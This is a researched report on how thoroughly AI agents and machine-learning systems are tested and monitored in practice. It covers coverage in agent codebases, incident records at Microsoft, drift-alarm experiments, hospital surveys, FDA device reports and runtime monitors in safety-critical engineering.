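About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without failing. Tests therefore missed more than 40% of the faults in the code they did run, because they checked too little. In the chatbot example, a developer could call the function twice and check only that it returns some text. Coverage would be 100%, but the tests would still pass after "in" was changed to "not in", as long as both routes returned text.

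Two of the agents show that the number of tests is a poor measure of how thoroughly code is tested. Aider, a coding assistant, and PR-Agent, which reviews code, are both written in Python and have about 20,000 lines each. Aider has 489 tests and PR-Agent has 478, but Aider's tests run 54% of the lines that depend on the model and detect 35% of the artificial faults, about twice PR-Agent's 27% and 17%.

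Coverage also varied with the kind of decision. The tests had tried every outcome at only a quarter of the 700 decision points the researchers examined in the model-dependent code. They fully covered 15 of 30 decision points in rules that allow or forbid an action, the highest share, but only 14 of 98 in code that coordinates a long task and 9 of 51 in code that recovers from errors. Rules are easier to test because a test needs only a request and the expected yes or no, whereas a test of error recovery has to recreate everything the agent did before the error. The gap matters because many of an agent's harder problems arise in long tasks.

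Kimi Code, a coding agent from Moonshot AI, did best, with 93% line coverage in the model-dependent code and a mutation score of 71%. Its developers had built reusable imitations of the model and its surroundings, which made unusual situations easier to set up. But all ten projects relied heavily on mocks, so a high score is good evidence that the harness handles the replies its developers imagined, but little evidence about the replies the real model gives.

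Artificial faults may differ from real ones, so the researchers also used real bugs. Their tool, which writes tests for the harness, found 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best competing tool found 2. In the latest versions of the agents, it found 122 bugs, of which 88 were new and developers had confirmed 69. Xiong and colleagues had an interest in showing that existing tests were poor, since they were offering an improvement, but the confirmed bugs are strong evidence for their case. Even their tool missed 207 of the 250 past bugs.

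Low coverage is stronger evidence than high coverage. If no test runs the code that requests approval, the tests provide no evidence that it works. Even if a test runs it, an assessor has to find out what the test checks and whether a mock has replaced the part in question.

### Deep learning projects before agents

Developers left models untested well before agents became popular. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the older studies, examined 9,129 projects built with TensorFlow, a library for deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). It found no unit tests in 68% of the projects. In 56% of the projects that did have tests, fewer than 30% of the files had any link to a test.

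Wang and colleagues took their projects from Papers With Code, a website that links research papers to their software. Many of the projects were therefore built to produce a result for publication, so the 68% is a poor estimate for products with users. It may also be too low, because they counted a project as tested if a Python file had "test" in its name or location, and researchers often name a script "test.py" when it measures a model's accuracy on held-out data.

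More than 70% of the tests were for network layers or utility code, such as functions that load data. About half of the test files checked inputs and outputs, such as whether a layer produced a table of the right size. Few tests covered the loss function, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are during training. One programmer chose an unsuitable loss function for a model that predicted match results, and the program reported zero loss and 100% accuracy with no error message. A unit test that rejected a loss of exactly zero would have exposed the mistake.

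*Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (Ali, Riganelli and Mariani, 2024) covers more popular projects, the 100 with the most stars for each of three deep learning libraries. Of these 300 projects, 232 (77%) had tests, and 128 had tests that involved the model (55% of the projects with tests, or 43% of all 300). Unit tests appeared in 110 projects, performance tests in 28, and security tests in only 2.

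Ali and colleagues also looked for published coverage reports and found them in 69 projects. Two thirds of these reported coverage of at least 80%, far above the averages Xiong and colleagues measured in agents. Selection explains part of the difference, because teams with high coverage are more likely to publish it. Only 50 of the 128 projects that tested their models had a report.

*An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) identified 17 properties that were tested across 11 machine learning projects. Developers frequently tested only about a fifth to a third of these properties, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. Bias and fairness accounted for 6% of the testing in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision. Security and privacy accounted for 2% in computer vision and 0.5% in language processing. Eleven projects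 are too few for precise estimates, but it is plausible that developers test these properties less than correctness or consistency. A developer can state in one line that two runs should give nearly the same number, while a fairness test requires someone to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

### Why most projects have tests and testing is still thin

These results seem to conflict, since the share of projects with tests ranges from 32% to 87%. Much of the difference comes from which projects the researchers selected:

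| Study | Projects | Share with tests | What the tests check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 9,129 deep learning projects linked to papers | 32% | Over 70% of tests cover layers or utility code |
| Ali and colleagues | 300 of the most popular deep learning projects | 77% | 43% of projects test the model |
| Dai and colleagues | 157 agents with at least 100 stars | 87% | 5% of projects have prompt-injection or other adversarial tests |
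| Hasan and colleagues | 439 active agent applications | All, by selection | 5% of tests concern the model and 1% the prompt |

Popular projects are more likely to have tests. Hasan and colleagues did not require applications to have any stars, so their sample gives a rough estimate for less popular projects. Of the 1,144 active applications they found, only 439 (38%) had at least two test files. They identified test files by name and will have missed some that were named differently, so the true share is probably higher.

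Distinguishing whether a project has tests from what those tests check resolves the rest of the conflict. A project counts as tested if it has a single test file, even if that file only checks how the program formats dates. Most popular projects can therefore have tests even though few of those tests check how the model behaves. For a safety case, what the tests check matters far more. For example, 2,000 tests of an agent's menus and settings do not support a claim that it will not leak customer records.

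The number of tests will probably keep growing, because AI agents now write many of them. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined code changes that coding agents had submitted to other people's projects. The share that included tests rose over time from 31% to 52%, but the study did not assess the tests' quality. An agent that misunderstands a task may write the same misunderstanding into both the code and its test, and the test will then pass.

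### What repositories leave out

A company can publish an agent's code but keep its best tests private. It has good reason to withhold evaluation questions, since a model that has seen the answers in training will score higher than its ability warrants. Dai and colleagues note that a repository may also omit safeguards that run on the company's servers or those of the model's supplier. Someone reading public code cannot ask about these private tests and safeguards, as Google's engineers could when they interviewed teams for the ML Test Score.

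Much of the checking described in the interviews would leave no trace in a repository either. When an expert reads an agent's outputs or an engineer watches a canary release, there may be no test file. A project with few tests of its model may therefore be better checked than it looks, but it is impossible to tell from the code alone.

Repositories are also a weak guide to whether anyone uses the tests. Ali and colleagues found GitHub workflows, which are files of instructions for automatic tasks, in 161 of their 300 projects, but only 54 projects had workflows that ran tests. Some of the others may run tests through another service or by hand. Even automatic tests give little protection if the team can release the software after a failure. An engineer who sees a failed test may stop the release, rerun the test until it passes, or disable it. To find out which happened, an assessor needs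 the dated results of past test runs and the release decisions that followed, and companies rarely publish either.

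## Incident records and trials of monitoring tools

Companies rarely publish their incident records, but two groups of researchers have analysed Microsoft's. Monitors detected about 62% of the incidents in its generative AI services up to early 2024, and 74% of the high-severity incidents on one of its platforms in spring 2025. These figures exclude failures that nobody noticed, and they come largely from monitors that check for errors and slow responses. Much less evidence exists about monitors that track a model's inputs and predictions, and few researchers have tested them in live use.

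### Who found the incidents at Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, including Azure OpenAI, through which other companies use OpenAI's models. An incident is a record that a monitor, an engineer or a customer opens about a suspected fault. The researchers searched for incidents by service name and by words such as "GPT" in the title. They left out incidents that were still open and collected the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services for comparison. Company policy kept them from publishing exact totals, but they mention hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents.

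| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that monitors found | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| Incidents that people found | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' incidents | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's incidents | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The 38.3% includes incidents found by engineers as well as by customers, so it is not the share of incidents that reached customers first. Excluding false alarms hardly changes the figure. People found about 39% of the real incidents in generative AI services and about 14% of those in other services.

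Part of the difference probably comes from the age of the services. Almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors found, compared with 74 for other services.

One of the monitors opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. This threshold works well for outages, but it misses a fault that makes 3% of calls fail every hour, and it can't detect calls that succeed but return a bad answer. In a smaller set of high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or harmful text that a content filter let through. Users often reported these incidents. One possible cause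 was a worn-out graphics processor that produced gibberish.

Mitigating an incident means stopping its effect on users, sometimes before anyone has repaired the cause. Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long in generative AI services as in the others. Engineers mitigated incidents faster when a monitor had found them. The researchers attribute this partly to the monitors, whose reports often link to a troubleshooting guide. But engineers tend to build monitors and write guides for faults they already know, which are easier to fix anyway. The extra human reports in generative AI services don't explain the whole delay, because incidents there took longer whether a monitor or a person had found them.

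*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports newer figures from a Microsoft platform that runs language models for customers. It covers all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. In 115 of them (74%), an automatic alert came before any customer report. A quarter of April's incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of May's took more than about 49 hours, measured from the start of the fault rather than its discovery.

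Monitoring may well have improved, but the rise from 62% to 74% doesn't establish this because the two figures cover different kinds of incidents. The earlier figure covers incidents of every severity, many of them in unfinished services, while the later one covers only serious incidents on one platform. Serious incidents are often outages, which monitors find most easily.

### Failures missing from the records

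Ranganathan and colleagues also sorted the 156 incidents by HTTP error code, the number a web server returns when it can't complete a request. The counts add up to 156, so every incident involved an error of this kind. That includes the five or so incidents due to invalid output, such as one in which a speech model produced malformed text that other software couldn't read.

The records therefore contain no incident in which the platform returned a normal response but the answer was wrong. Three months of heavy use probably produced some such failures. Users may not have noticed them, blamed them on the model's general limitations, or reported them through another channel. Engineers may also have rated them as less severe. This kind of study includes a failure only if someone recognises it as a failure, records it and considers it serious.

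The detection share is the fraction of real failures that people or monitors notice, recognise and record. It is easily confused with the share of recorded incidents that monitors found. Suppose a service has 60 outages and 40 episodes of wrong answers in a year. Monitors find 54 of the outages, and customers report the other 6 outages and 8 of the episodes of wrong answers. The database holds 68 incidents, of which monitors found 79%. But monitors found only 54% of all the failures, and 32 episodes of wrong answers were never recorded.

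Now suppose the customers get tired of reporting wrong answers. The database shrinks to 60 incidents and the monitors' share rises to 90%, though the company knows about fewer of its failures. A new feedback button would bring in more reports and make the monitors look worse.

Such a database is still good evidence that certain failures happen, and of how they unfold and how long repairs take. If customers found most of the recorded cases of bad output, the monitors are clearly weak at catching them. But the database alone isn't enough to calculate what share of all failures was detected, because the number of unrecorded failures has to come from another source, such as a random sample of outputs or faults that the team plants on purpose.

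### How many alerts are real

Incident databases also leave out alerts that an engineer dismisses without opening an incident. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why there may be a great many of these.

If a team checks 200 features of a model once a day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the team should expect 2 false alarms a day, or 200 in 100 days. If a real fault occurs once in those 100 days, and the checks have an 80% chance of catching it with a single alert, the team should expect 0.8 real alerts over the same period. About 1 alert in 250 would then be real.

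More generally, let *n* be the number of checks a day, *f* the false alarm rate of each check, *r* the chance of a real fault on a given day and *d* the chance of catching it. The share of alerts that are real is

*rd* / (*rd* + *nf*)

which here is 0.008 / (0.008 + 2), or 0.4%. The share is low because there are 200 chances of a false alarm every day and only a 1% chance of a real fault.

The team could make the checks stricter, so that the false alarm rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of catching a fault falls to 50%. About 1 alert in 41 is then real, but the team misses half the faults. Over 1,000 days with 10 real faults, the two settings compare as follows, if each alert takes ten minutes to investigate:

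| Illustrative setting | False alarms | Faults caught | Real alerts | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (1% false alarms, 80% detection) | 2,000 | 8 of 10 | 1 in 250 | 335 hours |
| Strict (0.1% false alarms, 50% detection) | 200 | 5 of 10 | 1 in 41 | 34 hours |

The sensitive setting catches three more faults but takes about 300 more hours of work, or 100 hours per additional fault. The extra work is worthwhile if a fault can cost a bank millions, but not if it only makes film recommendations slightly worse.

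The comparison assumes that engineers investigate every alert. If they skim the 2,000 false alarms and overlook half of the real alerts among them, they catch only 4 faults with the sensitive setting, fewer than with the strict one. Alert fatigue can therefore make a more sensitive monitor less protective, and adding monitors does not always help.

Teams can reduce false alarms by looking at alerts together. A broken data table might disturb 30 features at once. If false alarms are independent, eight or more of the 200 checks will fire on the same day by chance only about once in 1,000 days. A team that reacts only to such clusters would have almost no false alarms and would still catch the broken table, but it would miss a fault in a single feature, such as a distance that always arrives as zero.

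Features are also rarely independent. A public holiday can change the amounts, times and places of purchases together. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes data validation at Meta, reports datasets with tens of thousands of features, many of them highly correlated and some far more important to the model than others. Checks that treat every feature separately and equally will raise false alarms on such data. Meta's engineers had abandoned an earlier validation method, and the new system was meant to alert them only when bad data would make the retrained model perform worse.

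If 11% of the incidents that monitors raised at Microsoft were false alarms, 89% were real, a much larger share than in the example. The figures are compatible because Microsoft's researchers counted incidents, while the example counts every alert, including those that an engineer closes in a few seconds. The monitored conditions also differ, since a service that fails 4% of its calls is clearly in trouble, but a feature with an unusual average may be healthy.

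The rate of false alarms also depends on how a false alarm is defined. Chen and colleagues counted an incident as real even if the fault went away by itself, as it did in 19.7% of the high-severity incidents they studied in detail. On the platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, engineers only watched in 75 of the 156 incidents (48%). Those incidents were real, but an engineer who gets up at night for one may still feel that the alert was unnecessary. A low rate of false alarms therefore doesn't rule out alert fatigue, which depends on how many alerts need action.

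Both studies measured the cloud operations around AI models and did not cover alerts about features or drift. For those alerts, the interviewed engineers gave only personal estimates. A company could easily collect better numbers by recording whether someone investigated each alert, what they found and whether they changed anything.

### What drift alarms are worth

Controlled experiments can measure false alarms directly, because the researcher knows when the data have changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public income dataset. He drew each day's records at random from the same data, so every alarm was false.

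One of the five detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It divides a feature's values into ten bins that each hold 10% of the reference data. For each bin, it calculates (*a* − 0.1) × ln(*a*/0.1), where *a* is the share of new records in that bin. The PSI is the sum of these values, and a PSI above 0.2 usually counts as drift.

The usual PSI threshold works badly on small samples. If 50 new records are sorted into ten bins, each bin should hold five. By chance, one may hold two and another nine, and these two bins alone add about 0.10 to the index, half the alarm threshold. In Singh's simulation, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, on fewer than 2 days with 200, and on practically none with 300 or more. A team that applies the usual threshold to a customer group with only 50 records a day would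 therefore get an alarm every day, whether or not the data had changed.

The results for the other detectors are harder to trust. A test with a 5% false alarm rate should raise a false alarm on an average of 1.5 days out of 30, even if it checks only one feature. Singh reports at most 0.4 days for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions and was set to that rate. He also concludes that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed results are the same for both thresholds. His conclusion about small samples is more reliable because it follows from the formula.

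Even a detector that finds every change would be of limited use if most changes did no harm. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested whether detecting drift leads to better predictions. They generated 500 artificial data streams of each of four types, with 1,000 examples per stream. Near the middle of every stream, the relation between inputs and correct answers changed abruptly. Three kinds of model learned from each stream as it arrived. Each alarm from a drift detector reset the model, which then had to start learning again. The researchers compared three detectors with a perfect one that always raised an alarm when the change came, and with no detector.

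The benefit depended on the size of the change. In one type of stream, the correct answers flipped, and models with a detector made clearly fewer errors. In another, the rule shifted only a little, and even the perfect detector did about as well as no detector. Models whose detector had correctly found the change did worse in this second type than models without a detector.

False alarms were more consistently harmful. The researchers tested 36 combinations of data, model and detector. More false alarms went with more errors in 26 of them and with fewer errors in 2. Slower detection went with more errors in 23 combinations and fewer in 3. Repeated correct alarms for the same change went with more errors in 12 of the 29 combinations where the researchers could test this.

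Resetting the model explains most of this. A reset model loses everything it has learned, most of which would still be useful after a small change. Vaquet and Hinder also cite earlier work on changes that only make the data noisier. Suppose a bank's fraud investigators are overworked and start to mislabel cases. The model's measured error rises and a detector correctly reports a change, but the old model may still be the best available. Retraining it on the new labels could make it worse.

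The experiment favored the detectors in some ways. Vaquet and Hinder chose abrupt changes in artificial data because previous work had found that these raised models' errors the most. That work found only marginal increases on the real datasets it examined. Detectors may therefore help even less with gradual changes in real data.

Two features of the set-up limit what a company can conclude from the results. The program acted on every alarm automatically, whereas many teams send the alarm to an engineer. A false alarm then takes up the engineer's time but doesn't change the model. The models also received the correct answer right after each prediction. A bank that waits months for its fraud labels can't keep a model up to date this way, and an early warning is more useful to it.

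Such experiments are hard to compare because researchers count alarms differently. Vaquet and Hinder's *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a formal definition and proposes one. An alarm is correct if it comes within a set time after the change. Any further alarm in that period is a repeat, and all others are false. Suppose a change happens on day 10 and a detector raises alarms on days 9, 14 and 18. With a five-day limit, one alarm is correct and two are false. With a ten-day limit, one is correct, one is a repeat and one is false. Vaquet and Hinder also accepted alarms shortly before the change, because a reset at that point helps almost as much, but their conclusions were the same without those alarms. An engineer who investigated the day 9 alarm when it was raised would have found nothing wrong. A vendor's claim that 90% of its alarms are correct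 therefore means little without the time limit.

Some researchers try to build monitors that ignore harmless changes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* introduces D3M, which measures how much different predictive models disagree. Disagreement on new data is a sign that the training data aren't enough to determine the right answer. In tests on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data, D3M raised few false alarms over harmless changes. Harmful changes are a better target than drift in general. But like any method that works without labels, D3M can't detect concept drift, a change in the correct answers for given inputs, if the inputs look the same. The models may then all agree on the same wrong answer.

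### Nine live evaluations among 78 tools and methods

Experiments like these leave open how well monitors work in a running business. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues shows how seldom anyone has published an answer. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, followed up citations, and ended with 94 sources. Of these, 37 were academic publications. The other 57 were "gray literature", which here means mostly company websites and preprints. Sixteen of the 94 sources report practitioners' experience, and the other 78 present a monitoring method or tool:

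| Evidence that the method or tool works | Academic publications | Gray literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Most of the 45 sources without an evaluation are vendors' websites. One vendor says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another says that it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. Such numbers show that a tool sells and can handle a heavy load, but not that it finds faults.

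Of the 24 offline or controlled evaluations, 22 are tests on stored data and 2 are user studies. Stored data are useful for checking whether a monitor finds known failures, but less useful for predicting how well it will work when labels arrive late, several faults occur at once, or an engineer has already received many alerts that morning.

Nine of the 78 sources is 12%, but the share depends heavily on which sources are counted. Half are product websites, where nobody would expect a scientific trial. Among the other 39 sources the share is 23%, and among the academic publications it is a third. However, Naveed and colleagues excluded methods with no sign of real-world development or use, so the share for all published monitoring research is probably lower than 12%. Vendors may also have run unpublished tests. The share in the gray literature, 1 in 54, is the relevant one for a company choosing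 a product.

The evidence is weakest for generative AI, the newest kind of system. Fifty of the 94 sources cover it, but 46 of those are gray literature. Changes in input features are among the properties that the sources most often describe monitoring. Only two sources describe monitoring concept drift, which matters more.

The live evaluations that Naveed and colleagues cite vary widely. *Deploying machine learning models for public policy* comes from government. Data Sentinel checks data against rules that engineers write, and its evaluation is one of the few to include business results. These results are valuable but indirect evidence, because they also depend on how well people respond to the alerts. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers detect and block harmful content, and testers attacked them for thousands of hours. Such attacks produce a record of what the monitor missed, which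 ordinary operation does not.

AlerTiger, a system at LinkedIn, comes closest to the feature checks that engineers described in interviews. *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system helps teams across the company monitor their models. It calculates statistics on each model's input features and output scores, then uses deep learning to find unusual changes in them over time. The designers had no clear definition of a healthy model and few labels, and teams replaced models and features so quickly that there was often little history to compare with.

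Live use is the right test for some of these difficulties. It can show whether a detector works on a model that is only three weeks old, and whether engineers understand its alerts well enough to act on them. A team can also count how many alerts led to a repair. Counting the failures that the detector missed is much harder, since few labels arrive to reveal them. A live trial therefore usually gives more information about false alarms than about missed faults, unless the team plants some faults itself, for example by freezing one feature in a shadow copy of the model and checking whether an alert follows.

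Suppose an assessor reviews a team that predicts clicks on advertisements. The team retrains its model every day and, against standard advice, has switched off 200 drift alerts. It can still measure the model's accuracy directly from users' clicks. The experiments by Vaquet and Hinder suggest that the team loses little by switching off the alerts, and it saves the hours it used to spend on false alarms. The assessor probably shouldn't count this as a loss of safety.

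A lender that waits months to learn whether borrowers repay, however, may have no better early warning than drift alerts, even though they are a poor one. Either company would find it hard to defend switching off its monitors for errors and outages, because automatic alerts found most of the known serious incidents in Microsoft's records.

The assessor therefore has to ask which failure a missing monitor would have caught and what else would catch it. The assessor also has to ask which failures an existing monitor would catch. A drift dashboard that has raised no alerts for a year is weak evidence that the model is sound, unless the team has shown, for instance by planting faults, that a harmful change would have triggered one.

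## Hospitals, medical devices and driverless cars

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies in which a wrong output costs money or annoys a user. Evidence from hospitals, medical devices and safety-critical engineering only weakly supports the idea that testing and monitoring are better where an error can injure someone and rules require monitoring. Driverless cars are the clearest exception, because their crash records are good enough to compare them with human drivers. Even so, in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways over behaviour that crash counts do not measure.

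### Which hospitals check their models

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to get worse or to return soon after discharge. A model that works at one hospital can fail at another with different patients or equipment, so each hospital needs to test it on its own data. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a national study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*. The study used 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning errors that affect some groups of patients more than others.

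The two percentages seem to count only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models. In the same survey, 44% of hospitals with models had checked all or most of them for bias, but 73% had checked at least a few. The headline that fewer than half of hospitals check for bias is true only if checking means evaluating all or most models.

In 2024 the association also asked whether hospitals monitored models after putting them into use. Among hospitals with predictive models, 79% said they monitored at least a few of them, and 58% monitored all or most. Another 18% did not know, so at most about 3% said they monitored none. The association asks the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology to answer, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, the hospital probably has no central record of how well they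 work.

The differences between hospitals are large:

| Hospitals with predictive models, 2024 | Checked accuracy of all or most | Checked bias of all or most | Monitored all or most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |

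Independent hospitals check their models least. For-profit hospitals' high figures may come from a few large chains that gave the same answers for all their hospitals. Healthcare Dive adds that, in the 2023 data, hospitals were more likely to check their models if they had high operating margins or built the models themselves. Nong points out that poorer hospitals tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which developers may have designed for very different patients. The hospitals with the most reason to test a model on their own data are therefore among the least likely to do it.

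Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive models. In 2024, 37 of every 100 independent hospitals used them, and about 23 of those 37 did not report monitoring all or most of their models. Of every 100 hospitals that belonged to a system, 86 used models, and about 33 of those 86 did not report monitoring all or most of them. A regulator that concentrated only on small independent hospitals would therefore miss most of the hospitals that use models without reporting this level of monitoring.

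The hospitals reported this themselves, and only about half of those invited answered in 2024. The questionnaire, like the general practitioner surveys, does not define "monitoring".

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The share using generative AI built into their electronic records rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. Richwine and colleagues report which tools hospitals use and who supplied them, but not whether anyone checks them. If the note-writing software records the wrong dose, the error goes unnoticed unless the doctor reads the note carefully.

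### Monitoring without an owner

Interviews suggest that much of the monitoring hospitals report is limited. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 doctors, computer scientists, legal experts and clinical informaticists (who manage a hospital's data systems). They found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining models, even at large academic hospitals. One chief informatics officer said that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had started by checking each model at least once a year. Such a hospital could truthfully say in a survey that it monitored all its models, although a fault could last almost a year before anyone looked.

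One computer scientist had worked at a medical institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The errors were discovered only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The laboratory system may not have used machine learning, but any model that took those results as inputs would have gone wrong too.

Participants often said somebody else should monitor the models. A machine learning researcher thought that it was not a researcher's job and that hospital IT teams were too busy with old software. Doctors see the outputs, but a legal expert compared relying on doctors to sending everybody off a football pitch except the goalkeeper. Doctors and nurses are also badly placed to see patterns. If a tool works poorly for a small group of patients, one nurse may notice a case in March and another nurse a case in July, and neither has reason to suspect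 more than bad luck.

Drawing on earlier sociological work, Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals also benefit from not knowing about harms, since they are not always liable for those they were unaware of. Their interviewees gave more ordinary reasons, saying that hospitals had too few staff and feared being left behind. Both explanations could be true, but the interviews are better evidence for the second.

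Radiology has more approved AI tools than any other medical specialty, and monitoring there is also at an early stage. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States with experience of AI or an interest in it. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mainly because their projects were still in early testing. The group's most common method was to compare the tool's results on old cases with the radiologists' written reports.

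This comparison is easy to set up, but it assumes the radiologist is right. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a small tumour, the case counts as a success. Some hospitals instead give radiologists a button to record whether they agree with the tool. One participant objected that people "often click the errors rather than the normals". Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. If radiologists click on 20 of the errors and 30 of the correct results, the recorded error rate is 40%, although the true rate is 5%.

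Participants also wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event". Doctors know what to report about a drug and to whom, but it is unclear whether a single fracture missed by an image-reading tool that finds 95% of fractures is an adverse event or expected performance.

The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes its recent efforts to monitor them. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found that the best evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies, mostly in wealthy countries and in technically advanced departments such as radiology. Published examples of monitoring are therefore probably better than ordinary practice.

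### A report form for broken hardware

Medical devices, unlike most software, have a national system for reporting harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, but they can report only the problems they hear about. Reporting is optional for individual doctors and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026).

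*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices. Two kinds of product, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). The paper states that fewer than five devices received more than 98% of the reports, but its own table does not support this. The table's reports cover 20 product types, and the four types with the most reports account for 776 (82%). Either way, most devices had no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) likewise found reports for only 36 of 691 devices.

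A device with no reports may be safe, little used or making errors that nobody recognised. The database does not record how often anyone uses a device, so 275 reports about a glucose monitor do not give a failure rate. The number may partly reflect a manufacturer that reports problems more carefully than its competitors. All 943 reports also lacked the place of the event, and 32% lacked its date.

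Most reports (857) describe malfunctions, 84 describe injuries and 2 describe deaths. In both deaths, the family either said the device was not involved or gave no sign that it was. Another report describes a heart analysis that wrongly came back negative. The manufacturer blamed a human analyst who had worked on the case, not the software.

The form has a deeper problem with predictions. A doctor can see that a pacemaker is broken when its battery fails, but may not be able to tell from one patient that a model is faulty. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives a patient who turns out to be healthy an 80% chance of having a disease. There is no obvious malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Now suppose the model gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. The model is badly wrong, but only someone who looks at all 100 patients together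 can see this. If each patient has a different doctor, 70 doctors see a healthy patient with a high score, and none has clear grounds for a report.

Drift causes the same difficulty. If a hospital starts to admit older patients and a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, no single error looks different from earlier ones. Doctors may also stop using a tool they find unhelpful, which people rarely think to report.

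Recalls give a rough idea of how much the reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, of which 43 were recalled by August 2024. They searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries:

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At least one report or safety notice | 77 | 21 (27%) |
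| None in either source | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with a report were about ten times as likely to be recalled, so a report is a warning sign. The absence of reports is much less reassuring, because about half of the recalled devices had none. Even fewer recalled devices may have had a report in advance, since Ren and colleagues did not require reports to come before the recall, and some safety notices may have announced the recall itself. But they matched records by device and manufacturer names, so they could also have missed some reports.

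Devices that combine software with hardware were also recalled more often than software alone, at 12% compared with 2%. Hardware may fail more often, but its failures are also easier to notice, and recall figures cannot separate the two explanations. *From model failure to system harm*, a review from September 2026, concludes that the literature still has no single estimate of how often medical AI harms patients relative to how much it is used.

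### Runtime monitors in safety-critical engineering

Engineers of safety-critical systems often try to catch errors as they happen. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model while it is working and can step in, for instance by handing control to a simpler system. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about this work and identified 17 difficulties. Eight of the interviewees worked at five companies, in fields that included cars, automated driving and telecommunications, and two were academic researchers who had worked in industry.

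Half of the participants had trouble defining what a monitor should check. Many models attach a confidence score to each output, but the engineers did not know how the scores related to accuracy. Suppose a monitor steps in whenever confidence falls below 80%. If a camera system overlooks a cyclist in heavy rain and reports an empty road with 97% confidence, the monitor will do nothing. To choose a threshold, the team would first have to measure how often the system is wrong at each level of confidence, in each kind of weather.

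A similar question came up about training data. One company required images "under varying weather conditions", and an engineer asked what that meant. Nobody had specified how many images should show snow, rain or darkness. Without that specification, a team can't tell whether the car is operating outside the conditions it was trained for, which is one of the most useful things a monitor could detect.

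Four participants could see only what went into a model and what came out, in one case because a supplier had built the model and would not reveal the details. The monitor also has to run on a car's small computer without slowing it down, and it can make the system worse at its main task. If a model detects 98 of 100 obstacles, and a monitor that has to confirm each detection wrongly rejects 5% of them, the system will act on only about 93.

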